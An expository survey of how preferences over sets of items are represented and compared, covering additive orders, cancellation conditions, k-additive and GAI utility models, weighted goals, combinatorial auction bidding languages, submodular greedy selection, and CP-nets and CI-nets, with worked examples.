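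*The Enumeration of Comparative Probability Relations* (Fine and Gill, 1976) gives upper and lower bounds on the number of additive orders for n items, each of the form 3^(cn²) for some constant c. The number of bits needed to specify an additive order therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of items, while for arbitrary orders it more than doubles with each new item.

### De Finetti's question

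Every additive order satisfies the independence axiom. If the converse were true, one could show that a person's order is additive by checking that no added item reverses a preference, without finding any weights.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti asked about the converse in the theory of probability. He wanted to base probabilities on judgements that one event is more likely than another. Here the items are possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, the sets are events, and the weights are probabilities. Probabilities have to add up to 1, but multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the order, so the mathematics is the same as for bundles of welcome items. De Finetti conjectured that an order on events always comes from some probabilities if it is complete and transitive, satisfies independence, and puts every uncertain event between the impossible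 and the certain. *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement* (Snow, 2005) traces the conjecture to a 1949 paper in which de Finetti replied to the mathematician George Pólya, who thought that numbers should play little part in describing beliefs.

This is true of strict orders for up to four items. In 1959, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample with five. Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn’s Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, list the four comparisons in it that rule out any weights. With the items numbered from worst to best, they are:

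| Comparison | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|
| {1,2} ≻ {4} | w₁ + w₂ > w₄ |
| {1,4} ≻ {2,3} | w₁ + w₄ > w₂ + w₃ |
| {2,4} ≻ {1,5} | w₂ + w₄ > w₁ + w₅ |
| {3,5} ≻ {1,2,4} | w₃ + w₅ > w₁ + w₂ + w₄ |

Adding up the left-hand sides gives 2w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃ + 2w₄ + w₅. The right-hand sides have the same total, so this number would have to be greater than itself.

An order can contain all four comparisons and still satisfy independence. One such order ranks sets by total weight, using the weights 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8, and then breaks the ties. Under these weights, the two sets in each row of the table tie, at totals of 7, 10, 11 and 14. The only other ties come from adding the same items to both sides of one of these four, as when {1,2,3} ties with {3,4}. The order breaks each of the four ties in the direction shown in the table, and every tie that follows from it in the same direction. No three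 sets have the same total, so these choices cannot form a cycle, and the result is a strict order that satisfies independence.

The lower half of this order runs as follows from worst to best, with 12 standing for {1,2}: ∅, 1, 2, 3, 4, 12, 5, 13, 23, 14, 15, 24, 25, 34, 123, 124. The upper half consists of the complements of these sets in reverse order, starting with 35. Maclagan gives the same order as an example in *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*. Breaking all four ties the other way also gives a counterexample, which is the one Snow presents.

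In practice, the contradiction means that people who all have this order can all gain by trading. Suppose four of them hold {4}, {2,3}, {1,5} and {1,2,4}. If they pool their eight items and redistribute them as {1,2}, {1,4}, {2,4} and {3,5}, everyone can get a bundle they like better. This would be impossible if they shared the same additive utility function, because the total value of the pool would be fixed.

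Snow gives a similar interpretation for beliefs. Suppose each set is a bet that pays $1 if the outcome is in the set. Someone with this order who could choose one bet from each row would choose the four on the left, expecting to win more than with the four on the right. But each outcome appears equally often on both sides, so the two collections always pay the same. Snow does not think this makes the beliefs irrational, only that they serve the person badly in this task.

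The order is nearly additive. Maclagan shows that ranking {4} above {1,2}, and reversing the three other comparisons that independence then requires, makes it additive with weights 7, 10, 16, 20 and 22. These weights agree with the original order on 492 of the 496 pairs formed by the 32 sets.

### The condition that closes the gap

The contradiction arises because every item occurs equally often on the two sides of the table. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, calls two lists of sets balanced if each item belongs to as many sets in one list as in the other. The same set may appear more than once in a list. The finite cancellation condition, which goes back to Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg and to a 1964 paper by Dana Scott, rules out contradictions of this kind:

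- Let A₁, …, Aₘ and B₁, …, Bₘ be balanced lists. If Aᵢ ≽ Bᵢ for every i from 1 to m − 1, then Bₘ ≽ Aₘ.

A relation that compares every pair of sets is additive exactly when it satisfies this condition for every length m. With m = 2, the lists A, B ∪ {x} and B, A ∪ {x} are balanced if x belongs to neither A nor B, so A ≽ B implies A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}, which is a form of independence. With m = 3, the lists A, B, C and B, C, A give transitivity. The five-item counterexample violates the condition at m = 4.

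Additive orders satisfy the condition because balanced lists have the same total weight. The converse is harder to prove. *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023) outlines the proof. Each comparison between two sets gives a linear inequality on the weights, like those in the table. By a theorem of linear algebra, a finite system of such inequalities either has a solution or contains some that add up to a contradiction, perhaps with the same inequality used several times. Such a sum corresponds to two balanced lists that violate the condition. So if the condition holds for lists of every length, suitable weights exist.

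Larger collections of items require longer lists. Conder and Slinko count how many different comparisons a contradiction may need, allowing any of them to be repeated. For strict orders on five items, ruling out contradictions among four comparisons is enough, and for six items, among five. For any larger number n, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg's work shows that n + 1 is always enough, while Peter Fishburn proved that anything less than n − 1 is too few and conjectured that n − 1 is always enough. Conder and Slinko disproved the conjecture with seven items whose weights of 27, 25, 24, 22, 19, 15 and 11 produce seven basic ties. They broke the ties so that all seven comparisons together lead to a contradiction but no six of them do. An order on seven items can therefore pass every test that involves up to six different comparisons and still not be additive.

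Ibeling and colleagues use Fishburn's result to prove that no finite list of axiom patterns about comparisons alone can capture exactly the additive orders. Any finite list that all additive orders satisfy is also satisfied by some non-additive order on a large enough collection. If the axioms may also mention sums, as in "the value of A plus the value of B is at least the value of C", a finite list is enough, and Ibeling and colleagues give a short one.

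Linear programming can replace checking the cancellation conditions one at a time. Given a list of comparisons, it can find weights that fit them or show that there are none, in time polynomial in the length of the list. But the list can be very long, since a complete order on the bundles of twenty items ranks over a million sets.

### Choosing a set on a budget

Weights make it easy to compare two sets. When there is no limit, they also make it easy to find the best set, which contains every item with a positive weight. Finding the best set is harder when items have costs and the total cost must stay within a budget. This is the knapsack problem, named after a hiker's decision about what to pack.

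A natural method is to buy the items with the highest value per pound first. Consider a shopper with £10 and three items whose values add up:

| Item | Cost | Value | Value per £ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | £6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Blanket | £5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| First-aid kit | £5 | 7 | 1.4 |

The shopper buys the radio first and has £4 left, which is too little for anything else, so the total value is 9. The blanket and the first-aid kit together cost exactly £10 and are worth 14. The loss can be much greater. With a budget of £100, a shopper using this method buys a £1 item worth 2 first and then cannot afford a £100 item worth 100.

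A small change to this method ensures that the shopper always gets at least half the best possible total. After setting aside every item that costs more than the whole budget, the shopper compares the method's bundle with the most valuable single item and takes the better of the two. The items bought before the first one that doesn't fit, together with that item, cost more than the budget and offer the highest value per pound, so no affordable bundle is worth more. Either the items already bought or the one that didn't fit must therefore be worth at least half the best total.

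Finding the exact optimum is harder. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that it is NP-complete to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. This is the knapsack problem for items whose values equal their costs, with the target as both the budget and the value to reach. The problem is still manageable when costs are small whole numbers. One considers the items in turn and records in a table the best value obtainable with each budget from £0 to £10. For each new item and budget, the best value comes either from leaving the item out or from buying it and spending the rest as well as possible on earlier items. In the example, buying the first-aid kit leaves £5, for which the table already contains the blanket's value of 7, so the answer is 14. The table has only 33 entries for three items and eleven budgets, but each extra digit in the budget makes it about ten times larger,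 so the method does not run in polynomial time.

### When a sum is close enough

Few people's preferences are exactly additive, but approximate weights can still be useful. Suppose that the sum of the weights differs from a person's true value by at most e for every bundle on offer. The bundle with the highest sum is then worth at most 2e less to the person than the best bundle, because its sum can be too high by at most e and the best bundle's sum too low by at most e. This bound holds for any budget. Weights are therefore a good choice when interactions between items are small compared with the differences in value between bundles.

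Even in the torch example, a sum does fairly well if the weights take account of combinations. Each item's weight can be the average of what it adds to the four bundles that lack it. The torch adds 1 to the empty bundle, 1 to the lantern, 8 to the batteries and 3 to the batteries and lantern, for an average of 3.25. The batteries average 4.25 and the lantern 5.75. These weights rank 26 of the 28 pairs of bundles correctly. The two errors come from ranking the torch and batteries below the other two-item bundles. No additive order can do better, because it must get either L ≻ T or TB ≻ BL wrong, and either L ≻ B or TB ≻ TL wrong. The worst mistake these weights can cause is choosing the torch and lantern, worth 8, when the torch and batteries, worth 10, are available.

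Weights from valuing each item separately are worse. These weights are 1, 2 and 7, which add up to 3 for the torch and batteries, against 7 for the lantern. Someone using them to choose between the two options would take the lantern and lose 3, because the torch and batteries are worth 10 together.

The loss from choosing items by their separate values depends on whether the items are substitutes or complements. Suppose a person may take k items, extra items never lower a bundle's value, and no bundle is worth more than the sum of its items' separate values. Taking the k items with the highest separate values then yields at least 1/k of the best possible value, because the chosen bundle includes the best single item and no k items can be worth more than k times that item's value. The loss can still be large. Someone who may take three items might choose three similar shirts worth 10 each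 but only 10 together, and miss three unrelated items worth 9 each and 27 together.

With complements there is no such guarantee, and better weights don't solve the problem. Suppose a left shoe and a right shoe are worthless separately but worth 100 as a pair, and two books are worth 40 each, or 80 together. For a person who follows the weights to choose the shoes when two items are allowed, the shoes' weights must add up to more than the books' weights. At least one shoe then has a higher weight than one of the books. Given a choice between those two items, the same person would take a single shoe, worth nothing, instead of a book worth 40.

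## Adding terms for items that interact

No weight for a single shoe can be right, because the value belongs to the pair. One remedy is to keep the sum but also give weights to groups of items, so that each shoe gets 0 and the pair gets 100. A group's weight, called an interaction term, is the value the group has beyond the values of its parts, and it can be negative. If a red shirt and a blue shirt are worth $10 each but only $10 together, each shirt gets 10 and the pair gets −10.

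### One coefficient for each group

Any utility function on sets becomes a sum once every group of items may have its own term. For the torch example, one can find the terms by starting with the smallest bundles:

- The terms for single items are their utilities, which are 1 for the torch, 2 for the batteries and 7 for the lantern.
- The torch and batteries are worth 10 together, 7 more than their separate values add up to, so the term for this pair is 7. The other two pairs are worth exactly the sum of their parts, so their terms are 0.
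- For the full set, the terms so far add up to 17, but the set is worth only 12. The term for all three items is therefore −5.

In general, let u(S) be the utility of a set S and m(S) its term. Then u(S) is the sum of m(T) over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself. Subtracting the terms of the smaller subsets from u(S) leaves m(S), so each utility function has exactly one list of terms, as Chevaleyre, Endriss and Lang (2006), in *Expressive Power of Weighted Propositional Formulas for Cardinal Preference Modelling*, point out. Mathematicians call the terms Möbius coefficients and the step from u to m the Möbius transform. There is also a direct formula:

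m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) u(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of items in S. For the three items, this gives 12 − (10 + 8 + 9) + (1 + 2 + 7) − 0 = −5.

The transform alone saves no space, since eight utilities become eight coefficients. It helps when most of the coefficients are 0.

### Stopping at pairs

A utility function is k-additive if every group of more than k items has coefficient 0. With k = 1 it is additive, apart from a possible constant for the empty set. With k = 2 it has terms for single items and pairs only. If the empty set is worth 0, the number of coefficients is as follows.

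| Items | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 175 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,350 | 1,048,575 |
| 40 | 40 | 820 | 10,700 | about 1.1 × 10¹² |

In the torch example, changing the triple coefficient from −5 to 0 makes the function 2-additive. The utility of the full set rises from 12 to 17, and the other utilities stay the same. The full set was already the best bundle, so the ranking does not change. Four coefficients are therefore enough to rank the bundles: 1, 2 and 7 for the items, and 7 for the torch with batteries.

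Dropping the triple coefficient does matter if the person faces a lottery. Suppose they can have the torch and batteries for certain, or toss a coin for either all three items or the lantern alone. With the original utilities, the certain option is worth 10 and the coin toss 9.5 on average. Without the triple coefficient, the coin toss is worth 12 on average, so it looks better.

It also matters when the person trades items against money. If the utilities are in pounds, someone who has the torch and batteries should pay at most £2 for the lantern, but under the simplified function they would pay up to £7. Auctions always involve such trade-offs, so Lehmann and colleagues assume bidders can measure the value of every bundle in money.

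Pair terms cannot reproduce every ranking. In any 2-additive function on three items, the utilities of the four sets with an odd number of items add up to the same total as those of the four sets with an even number, because each coefficient occurs equally often in both totals. An association choosing a committee from three candidates might prefer any committee with an odd number of members to any with an even number, to avoid tied votes. The odd committees would then need a higher total, so this order requires a triple term. Pair terms can represent all 48 strict orders on three items in which adding an item always improves a bundle.

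### Overlapping groups of attributes

Many choices involve attributes with several possible values, rather than items that are either included or left out. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) mentions the standard example of a restaurant meal, whose attributes are the wine and the main course. If the better wine depends on the course, separate scores for wines and courses cannot give the right order, but a table with one number for each pairing can. Conditional statements can also describe such a preference, without using numbers.

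A generalised additive independence (GAI) model extends this idea to many attributes. It puts them into groups, which may overlap, and gives each group a table with one number for every combination of its attributes' values. The utility of an alternative is the sum of its matching entries, one from each table. If every group contains only one attribute, the model is additive.

The name comes from a condition on lotteries. According to *UCP-Networks* (2013), a utility function is a sum of tables over certain groups exactly when the expected utility of any lottery depends only on the probabilities it gives to the combinations of values within each group. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, show how this condition can fail when each group is a single attribute. In their example, a person assigns 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy,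 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. One lottery makes all four outcomes equally likely, and another gives a 50% chance of both and a 50% chance of neither. Each lottery gives a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, but their expected utilities are 2 and 2.5. Health and wealth therefore need a joint table, even though weights of 2 and 1 would rank the four outcomes correctly.

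Gonzales and Perny, in *GAI Networks for Decision Making under Certainty*, give an example with eight attributes, A to H, each with two to five values. The groups are AB, CE, BCD, BDF, BG and H. The tables for these groups contain 37 numbers in total, while a list of all the alternatives would need 1,440.

A single entry in one of these tables means little by itself, because the entries can change without changing any alternative's utility. For example, we can add 3 to every entry in the AB table where B has its first value and subtract 3 from the matching entries in the BG table. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) describes this as utility flowing between tables through the attributes they share. This makes it harder to learn the tables from a person's answers, so Gonzales and Perny choose a reference value for each attribute and set certain entries to 0.

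#### Finding the best alternative

One cannot simply take the highest number in each table. In Gonzales and Perny's example these numbers add up to 49, but they require B to have different values in different tables. Variable elimination avoids this problem by removing one attribute at a time and recording the best that it can contribute:

- A shares a table only with B, so its best choice depends only on B. It contributes at most 8 if B has its first value and 7 if B has its second. These two numbers replace the AB table.
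- In the same way, E contributes at most 6 or 4, depending on C, and G contributes at most 9 or 6, depending on B.
- F shares a table with B and D. After adding G's contribution to that table, one keeps the best choice of F for each of the four combinations of B and D, which gives 13, 17, 14 and 15.
- C also shares a table with B and D. Including the contributions of A and E, the best choices of C give 17, 16, 20 and 15 for the same four combinations.
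- The sums are 30, 33, 34 and 30, so the third combination is best. H is independent of everything else and adds 10, for a total of 44.

Going back through the recorded choices gives the values of the other attributes.

The amount of computation depends on how large the tables become. In the order above, no table has more than eight entries. Eliminating B first would have created a table with 48 entries, because B shares tables with A, C, D, F and G, and its best value depends on all five.

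The number of steps elimination takes depends on a graph with a point for each attribute and a line between any two that share a table. Eliminating an attribute creates a table over all its remaining neighbours, which adds lines between any of them not already joined. The width of the graph is the smallest number w for which some elimination order never removes an attribute with more than w neighbours. With n attributes of d values each, elimination in that order takes roughly n × dʷ⁺¹ steps. If 100 yes-or-no attributes form a chain in which each interacts only with the next, the width is 1 and elimination takes about 400 steps. If every pair interacts, the width is 99 and elimination is no better than trying every alternative, even though each original table has only four entries.

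Gonzales, Perny and Dubus, in *Decision Making with Multiple Objectives using GAI networks*, use the same kind of graph to arrange the groups. They add lines until every cycle of four or more points has a line joining two points that are not next to each other in the cycle. The largest sets of points that are all joined to one another can then serve as groups, and these groups form a tree along which the computation runs.

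Gonzales and Perny's method assumes that every combination of values is available. If a constraint involves only attributes from one group, a large penalty in that group's table can enforce it. A budget is harder because it usually involves all the attributes.

### Weighted goals

People may find it easier to describe what they want than to fill in tables. A weighted goal is a formula built from items with "and", "or" and "not", together with a number. The utility of a set is the sum of the weights of the formulas it satisfies. The Möbius coefficients of the torch example are already weighted goals, such as 7 for "torch and batteries". But the following list gives the same eight utilities without any negative numbers:

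| Goal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Torch | 1 |
| Batteries | 2 |
| Lantern | 2 |
| Torch and batteries | 2 |
| Lantern, or torch and batteries | 5 |

The last goal adds 5 for having any working light. The triple coefficient is −5 because a person with both a lantern and a working torch still receives this 5 only once.

In *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals*, Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2009) work out which utility functions can be expressed under different restrictions on the formulas and weights. They also determine how hard it is to decide whether any set reaches a given utility. The table shows some of their results. A conjunction joins its parts with "and", a disjunction joins them with "or", and a goal that is always true may supply a constant where needed.

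| Formulas | Weights | Functions they can express | Does any set reach a given utility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single items and their absence | any | additive, plus a constant | polynomial time |
| Conjunctions of at most k items (k ≥ 2) | any | k-additive | NP-complete |
| Conjunctions of items | any | all | NP-complete |
| Conjunctions of items | positive | those with no negative Möbius coefficient | polynomial time |
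| Disjunctions of items | positive | some of those in which marginal values never rise as the set grows | polynomial time |
| Any formula without "not" | positive | all non-negative functions that never fall when items are added | polynomial time |
| Conjunctions of items and absences | positive | all non-negative functions | NP-complete |

Allowing "or" and "not" in formulas that mention at most k items still gives only the k-additive functions. For example, "torch and not batteries" with weight 5 is equivalent to "torch" with weight 5 and "torch and batteries" with weight −5.

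Finding the best set is easy when all weights are positive and no formula uses "not", because the full set satisfies every formula. It becomes hard once pairs can have negative weights, as they can in a 2-additive function. Uckelman and colleagues prove this using the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false can satisfy at least a given number of conditions like "p or q" or "p or not q". They turn each condition into goals whose weights add up to 1 if the choice satisfies the condition and 0 otherwise. For "p or q", the goals are p with weight 1, q with weight 1, and "p and q" with weight −1. The utility of a set is then the number of conditions it satisfies.

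The choice of formulas also affects how many goals are needed. Suppose a person values any non-empty set at 1. With disjunctions, one goal is enough, "at least one of the items". With conjunctions that may include "not", two goals are enough, a constant 1 and a weight of −1 for having none of the items. But Uckelman and colleagues show that if only conjunctions of items are allowed, every non-empty group needs its own goal, with weight 1 for groups of odd size and −1 for groups of even size. No shorter list exists, because the Möbius coefficients are unique. Twenty items therefore need 1,048,575 goals.

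Uckelman and colleagues express the preference for odd committees with a constant and one formula, whose length is at most n², where n is the number of candidates. If only conjunctions are allowed, the number of goals needed grows exponentially in the square root of n, even if the conjunctions may include "not". They prove this by showing that, for large n, short conjunctions alone give the wrong value for more than a quarter of all committees. Long conjunctions could correct these errors, but each one applies to so few committees that exponentially many are needed.

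### Bids with OR and XOR

Bidding languages also combine values for groups of items, but they count overlapping groups differently from weighted goals. With weighted goals, a set that contains the torch, batteries and lantern gets the weights for both "torch and batteries" and "batteries and lantern", because it satisfies both. If the two groups are instead atomic bids joined with OR, the auctioneer can accept only one of them, because there is only one pack of batteries.

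With XOR, the value of a set is the highest price among the atomic bids it contains. In *Preference Modeling by Weighted Goals with Max Aggregation*, Uckelman and Endriss (2008) point out that this means taking the maximum weight of the satisfied goals instead of their sum. Each goal gives at most one value, so a function needs at least as many goals as it has different values. This helps explain why XOR handles sums so badly. If twenty items are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, their bundles have more than a million different values, so XOR needs more than a million bids.

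OR cannot express substitutes, so Nisan considers languages that nest OR and XOR. In one of his examples, half of the m items are red and half are blue, and the bidder can use items of only one colour, each worth 1. A nested bid can express this with m atomic bids by joining the red items with OR, the blue items with OR, and the two groups with XOR.

Reversing the nesting, so that OR joins several XOR groups, makes the bid exponentially longer. Any red atomic bid and any blue one must be in the same XOR group, or else the auctioneer could accept both and charge for both colours. All the atomic bids must therefore be in a single XOR group, with a separate bid for each red set and each blue set. For 20 items, this takes more than 2,000 atomic bids instead of 20.

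A bidder can avoid choosing between the two nestings by adding the same imaginary "phantom" item to two atomic bids. The auctioneer can sell the phantom item only once, so she cannot accept both bids. In the torch example, the bidder can offer 1 for the torch, 2 for the batteries, 7 for the lantern with a phantom item, 10 for the torch and batteries with the same phantom item, and 12 for all three real items. This takes five atomic bids, compared with seven in XOR.

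Nisan proves that OR bids with phantom items can replace any nesting of OR and XOR without using more atomic bids. But a bidder who values any set containing at least half of the items at 1, and smaller sets at 0, still needs a separate atomic bid for every set of exactly half the items, which means 184,756 bids for twenty items.

### Decreasing marginal values

Sometimes knowing the general shape of a utility function is enough. A function is submodular if the marginal value of an item never rises as the set grows. Equivalently, u(A) + u(B) ≥ u(A ∪ B) + u(A ∩ B) for all sets A and B, where A ∪ B contains everything in either set and A ∩ B contains what they share. The utility function in the torch example is not submodular, because the torch adds 1 to the utility of the empty set but 8 to that of the batteries.

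Lehmann and colleagues point out that a valuation is submodular exactly when no complements appear, whatever the buyer already holds.

Submodularity helps with choosing a good set, though it does not make a function short to write down. If a person may take k items, the greedy method starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the item with the highest marginal value until it has k. This avoids taking three similar shirts, because after the first shirt the others add nothing.

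Choosing greedily does not always give the best set. Suppose lamp P lights rooms 1 to 3, lamp Q lights rooms 4 to 6, and lamp R lights rooms 2 to 5. The value of a set of lamps is the number of rooms it lights. Someone choosing two lamps greedily takes R first, which lights four rooms, and then P or Q, which adds one more for a total of five. P and Q together would light all six.

*Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) presents a theorem from 1978 by Nemhauser and colleagues that limits this loss. If the function is submodular, never falls when items are added and gives the empty set 0, the greedy set is worth at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible value, or about 63%. The argument is short:

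- Let V be the value of the best set of k items, and let g be the value of the greedy set so far. Adding all k items of the best set would raise the value to at least V, a gain of at least V − g.
- Because marginal values never rise, the k items' separate gains add up to at least as much as their joint gain. At least one of them therefore adds (V − g)/k or more, and the greedy method picks an item that adds at least as much.
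- Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of V, which is always less than 1/e.

With two items the bound is 75%, and the lamps reach 5/6, or about 83%.

The guarantee weakens gradually if the function is only approximately submodular. The submodularity ratio, γ, is the smallest possible ratio of the sum of several items' separate gains to their joint gain. The greedy method achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value. In the torch example with two items allowed, γ is 0.3, because the torch and batteries add 1 and 2 separately but 10 together. This guarantees only 26% of the best value, although the greedy choice of the lantern and batteries is worth 9 out of a possible 10. For the pair of shoes, γ is 0, so there is no guarantee.

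Submodularity also helps an auctioneer divide items among bidders to maximize total value. Lehmann and colleagues prove that finding the best division remains NP-hard even if all the bidders have submodular valuations. But the auctioneer can always achieve at least half the best total by going through the items one by one and giving each to the bidder for whom it adds the most value to what they already have. If bidders can have arbitrary complements, guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best total is NP-hard.

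## Conditional statements that hold all else equal

A diner might prefer white wine to red with fish soup, but red to white with vegetable soup. These two preferences describe how the soup and wine attributes interact without using numbers. Each is a conditional preference statement, a rule of the form "given this condition, prefer one value of an attribute to another, all else equal".

The words "all else equal" limit what the speaker is committed to. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He meant that a round table was better than a square one of much the same height, wood, finish and price, not that every round table was better than every square one. Kaci and Prade say more formally that a preference between two partly described alternatives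 still holds when someone completes both descriptions in the same way.

### Swaps and chains

If a dinner starts with fish soup, the diner's statement implies that changing only the wine, from white to red, makes the dinner worse. Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, call such a change a worsening swap. If a dinner has ten other yes-or-no attributes, this one statement implies 1,024 such swaps.

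Swaps can also form chains. If one swap leads from dinner A to dinner B, and a swap from a different statement leads from B to dinner C, then A is at least as good as C. In general, one alternative is at least as good as another if the two are identical or a chain of worsening swaps leads from the first to the second. This relation is reflexive and transitive, so it is a preorder. Two alternatives are uncompared if no chain connects them in either direction.

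Call a ranking of all the alternatives compatible if it satisfies every statement. If the statements don't contradict one another, a chain leads from A to C exactly when every compatible ranking puts A above C.

### A CP-net for a dinner

Boutilier and colleagues organise conditional statements in a conditional preference network (CP-net), a graph with a point for each attribute. If the preferred wine depends on the soup, for example, an arrow runs from soup to wine, and soup is called a parent of wine. Each attribute has a table that ranks its values for every combination of its parents' values.

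Dependence can be one-way. Brafman and Domshlak describe a car buyer who prefers a cheap car to an expensive one whatever the brand, but prefers Toyota among cheap cars and BMW among expensive ones. The graph for this buyer has an arrow from price to brand but none from brand to price.

One of the CP-nets in the paper by Boutilier and colleagues describes a dinner with three attributes:

| Attribute | Parent | Preferences |
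|---|---|---|
| Main course | none | meat over fish |
| Soup | main course | with meat, fish soup over vegetable soup; with fish, vegetable soup over fish soup |
| Wine | soup | with fish soup, white over red; with vegetable soup, red over white |

These five preferences produce the following order on the eight possible dinners, from best to worst.

| Place | Main course | Soup | Wine | Swap that leads to the next place |
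|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | meat | fish | white | white wine to red |
| 2 | meat | fish | red | fish soup to vegetable soup |
| 3 | meat | vegetable | red | red wine to white, or meat to fish |
| 4 | meat | vegetable | white | meat to fish |
| 4 | fish | vegetable | red | red wine to white |
| 5 | fish | vegetable | white | vegetable soup to fish soup |
| 6 | fish | fish | white | white wine to red |
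| 7 | fish | fish | red | none |

Of the 28 pairs of dinners, 12 differ in one attribute, so a single swap is enough to rank the two dinners in each. Chains of swaps rank the dinners in another 15 pairs. The diner's stated preferences don't determine which dinner is worse in the remaining pair, the two in fourth place. The meat dinner has the preferred main course but goes against the tables for both soup and wine, while the fish dinner goes against only the table for the main course.

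To find the best dinner, one chooses the best main course, then the best soup for that course, then the best wine for that soup. This method also works if some choices are already fixed. For example, if the kitchen has run out of meat, the method gives fish, vegetable soup and red wine.

If the arrows of a CP-net never form a cycle, its tables cannot contradict one another. Boutilier and colleagues prove this by constructing a compatible ranking. They start with an attribute that has no parents and put every dinner with meat above every dinner with fish. Within each group they do the same with the next attribute, and continue until they have ranked every dinner.

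Preferences that depend on each other in a cycle may or may not be consistent. Someone who wants a jacket and trousers of the same colour needs arrows in both directions, because the better jacket depends on the trousers and the better trousers on the jacket. These statements are consistent, and they put both matching outfits above both mismatched ones. But suppose the jacket should match the trousers while the trousers should contrast with the jacket. Starting from black and black, changing the trousers, then the jacket, then the trousers, then the jacket improves the outfit each time, yet leads back to black and black. If every preference is strict, no ranking satisfies these statements. Fargier and Mengin read each statement as "at least as good as", which makes all four outfits equally good.

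The person may rank all black directly above all white, with both mismatched outfits below them. Even the consistent version cannot express this ranking, because the two matching outfits differ in both attributes and each statement changes only one. Fargier and Mengin therefore also allow statements that change several attributes at once.

### Why CP-nets say little about bundles

A bundle fits the same format if each item is treated as an attribute with two values, present and absent. In the torch example, the person wants every item whatever else they have. The CP-net therefore has no arrows, and each of its three tables has a single line that ranks having the item above not having it. Every worsening swap removes one item, so a chain of these swaps leads from one bundle to another only if the first contains everything in the second.

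This order is set inclusion, and it settles 19 of the 28 pairs. A person would need a ranking only for the other nine, such as the torch against the lantern, or the torch and batteries against the lantern. With n welcome items, inclusion settles 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ pairs. Each item can be in both bundles, only in the larger one, or in neither, which gives 3ⁿ cases, and in 2ⁿ of these the bundles are identical. For ten items, inclusion settles 58,025 of 523,776 pairs, or about 11%. All 48 strict orders on bundles drawn from three items in which more is better have the same CP-net, so it cannot distinguish a person who needs a lantern from one who collects batteries.

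### Conditional importance networks

Since everyone with only welcome items has the same CP-net, a more useful question is which items matter more. Bouveret, Endriss and Lang, in *Conditional Importance Networks*, build a language around it for people who cannot or will not attach numbers to bundles. A conditional importance statement involves four groups of items that do not overlap, S⁺, S⁻, S₁ and S₂, some of which may be empty. It means that someone who has everything in S⁺ and nothing in S⁻ would rather have all of S₁ than all of S₂, all else equal. In symbols:

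R ∪ S⁺ ∪ S₁ ≻ R ∪ S⁺ ∪ S₂, for every set R of items outside the four groups.

A conditional importance network, or CI-net, is a list of such statements together with a standing rule that adding items always improves a bundle. Three statements are enough for the torch example:

- With the batteries, the torch matters more than the lantern.
- The batteries matter more than the torch, whether or not the person has the lantern.
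- Without the torch, the lantern matters more than the batteries.

Together with "more is better", they give this chain:

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| TBL ≻ TB | more is better |
| TB ≻ BL | with the batteries, torch over lantern |
| BL ≻ TL | batteries over torch |
| TL ≻ L | more is better |
| L ≻ B | without the torch, lantern over batteries |
| B ≻ T | batteries over torch |
| T ≻ ∅ | more is better |

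The chain includes all eight bundles, so its seven steps also determine the order of the other 21 pairs. None of the three statements is redundant, because each step compares two neighbours in the order and so cannot be inferred by transitivity through another bundle.

Without the conditions, the torch would beat the lantern, the lantern would beat the batteries and the batteries would beat the torch. Dropping only "without the torch" would wrongly put the torch and lantern above the torch and batteries. Dropping only "with the batteries" would wrongly put the torch alone above the lantern alone. Bouveret and colleagues use the same pattern, in which a third item reverses the preference between two others, to prove that CI-nets lose expressive power if their conditions can mention only items the person has, or only items the person lacks.

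With both kinds of condition, CI-nets can express every strict order in which more is better, including orders that leave some pairs uncompared. To put a set X above a set Y, one can write a statement that ranks the items found only in X above those found only in Y, on the condition that the person has every item X and Y share and no item that is in neither. Each such statement fixes every item, so it settles only one pair directly. A CI-net is much shorter than the full order only if its statements hold in many circumstances.

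CI-nets also need statements that compare groups of different sizes. Someone may prefer one item to all the others together, as under the lexicographic rule that favours the longer set. With n items, a CI-net can express this preference only if at least one statement compares that item with the other n − 1.

### Importance between attributes

Bouveret and colleagues developed CI-nets from TCP-nets, which extend CP-nets to represent trade-offs. *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony, 2011) defines TCP-nets. Suppose a traveller prefers a short flight to a long one and British Airways to KLM, and neither preference depends on the other. A CP-net ranks the short British Airways flight first and the long KLM flight last, but does not compare the other two options with each other. In a TCP-net, the traveller can add that flight length matters more than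 airline, which ranks the short KLM flight above the long British Airways flight.

One attribute is more important than another if, whenever all the remaining attributes are equal, the alternative with the better value for the first is preferred, whatever the values of the second. Importance can be conditional. For example, the length of the flight might matter more than the airline if the traveller has to give a talk the next day, and less otherwise.

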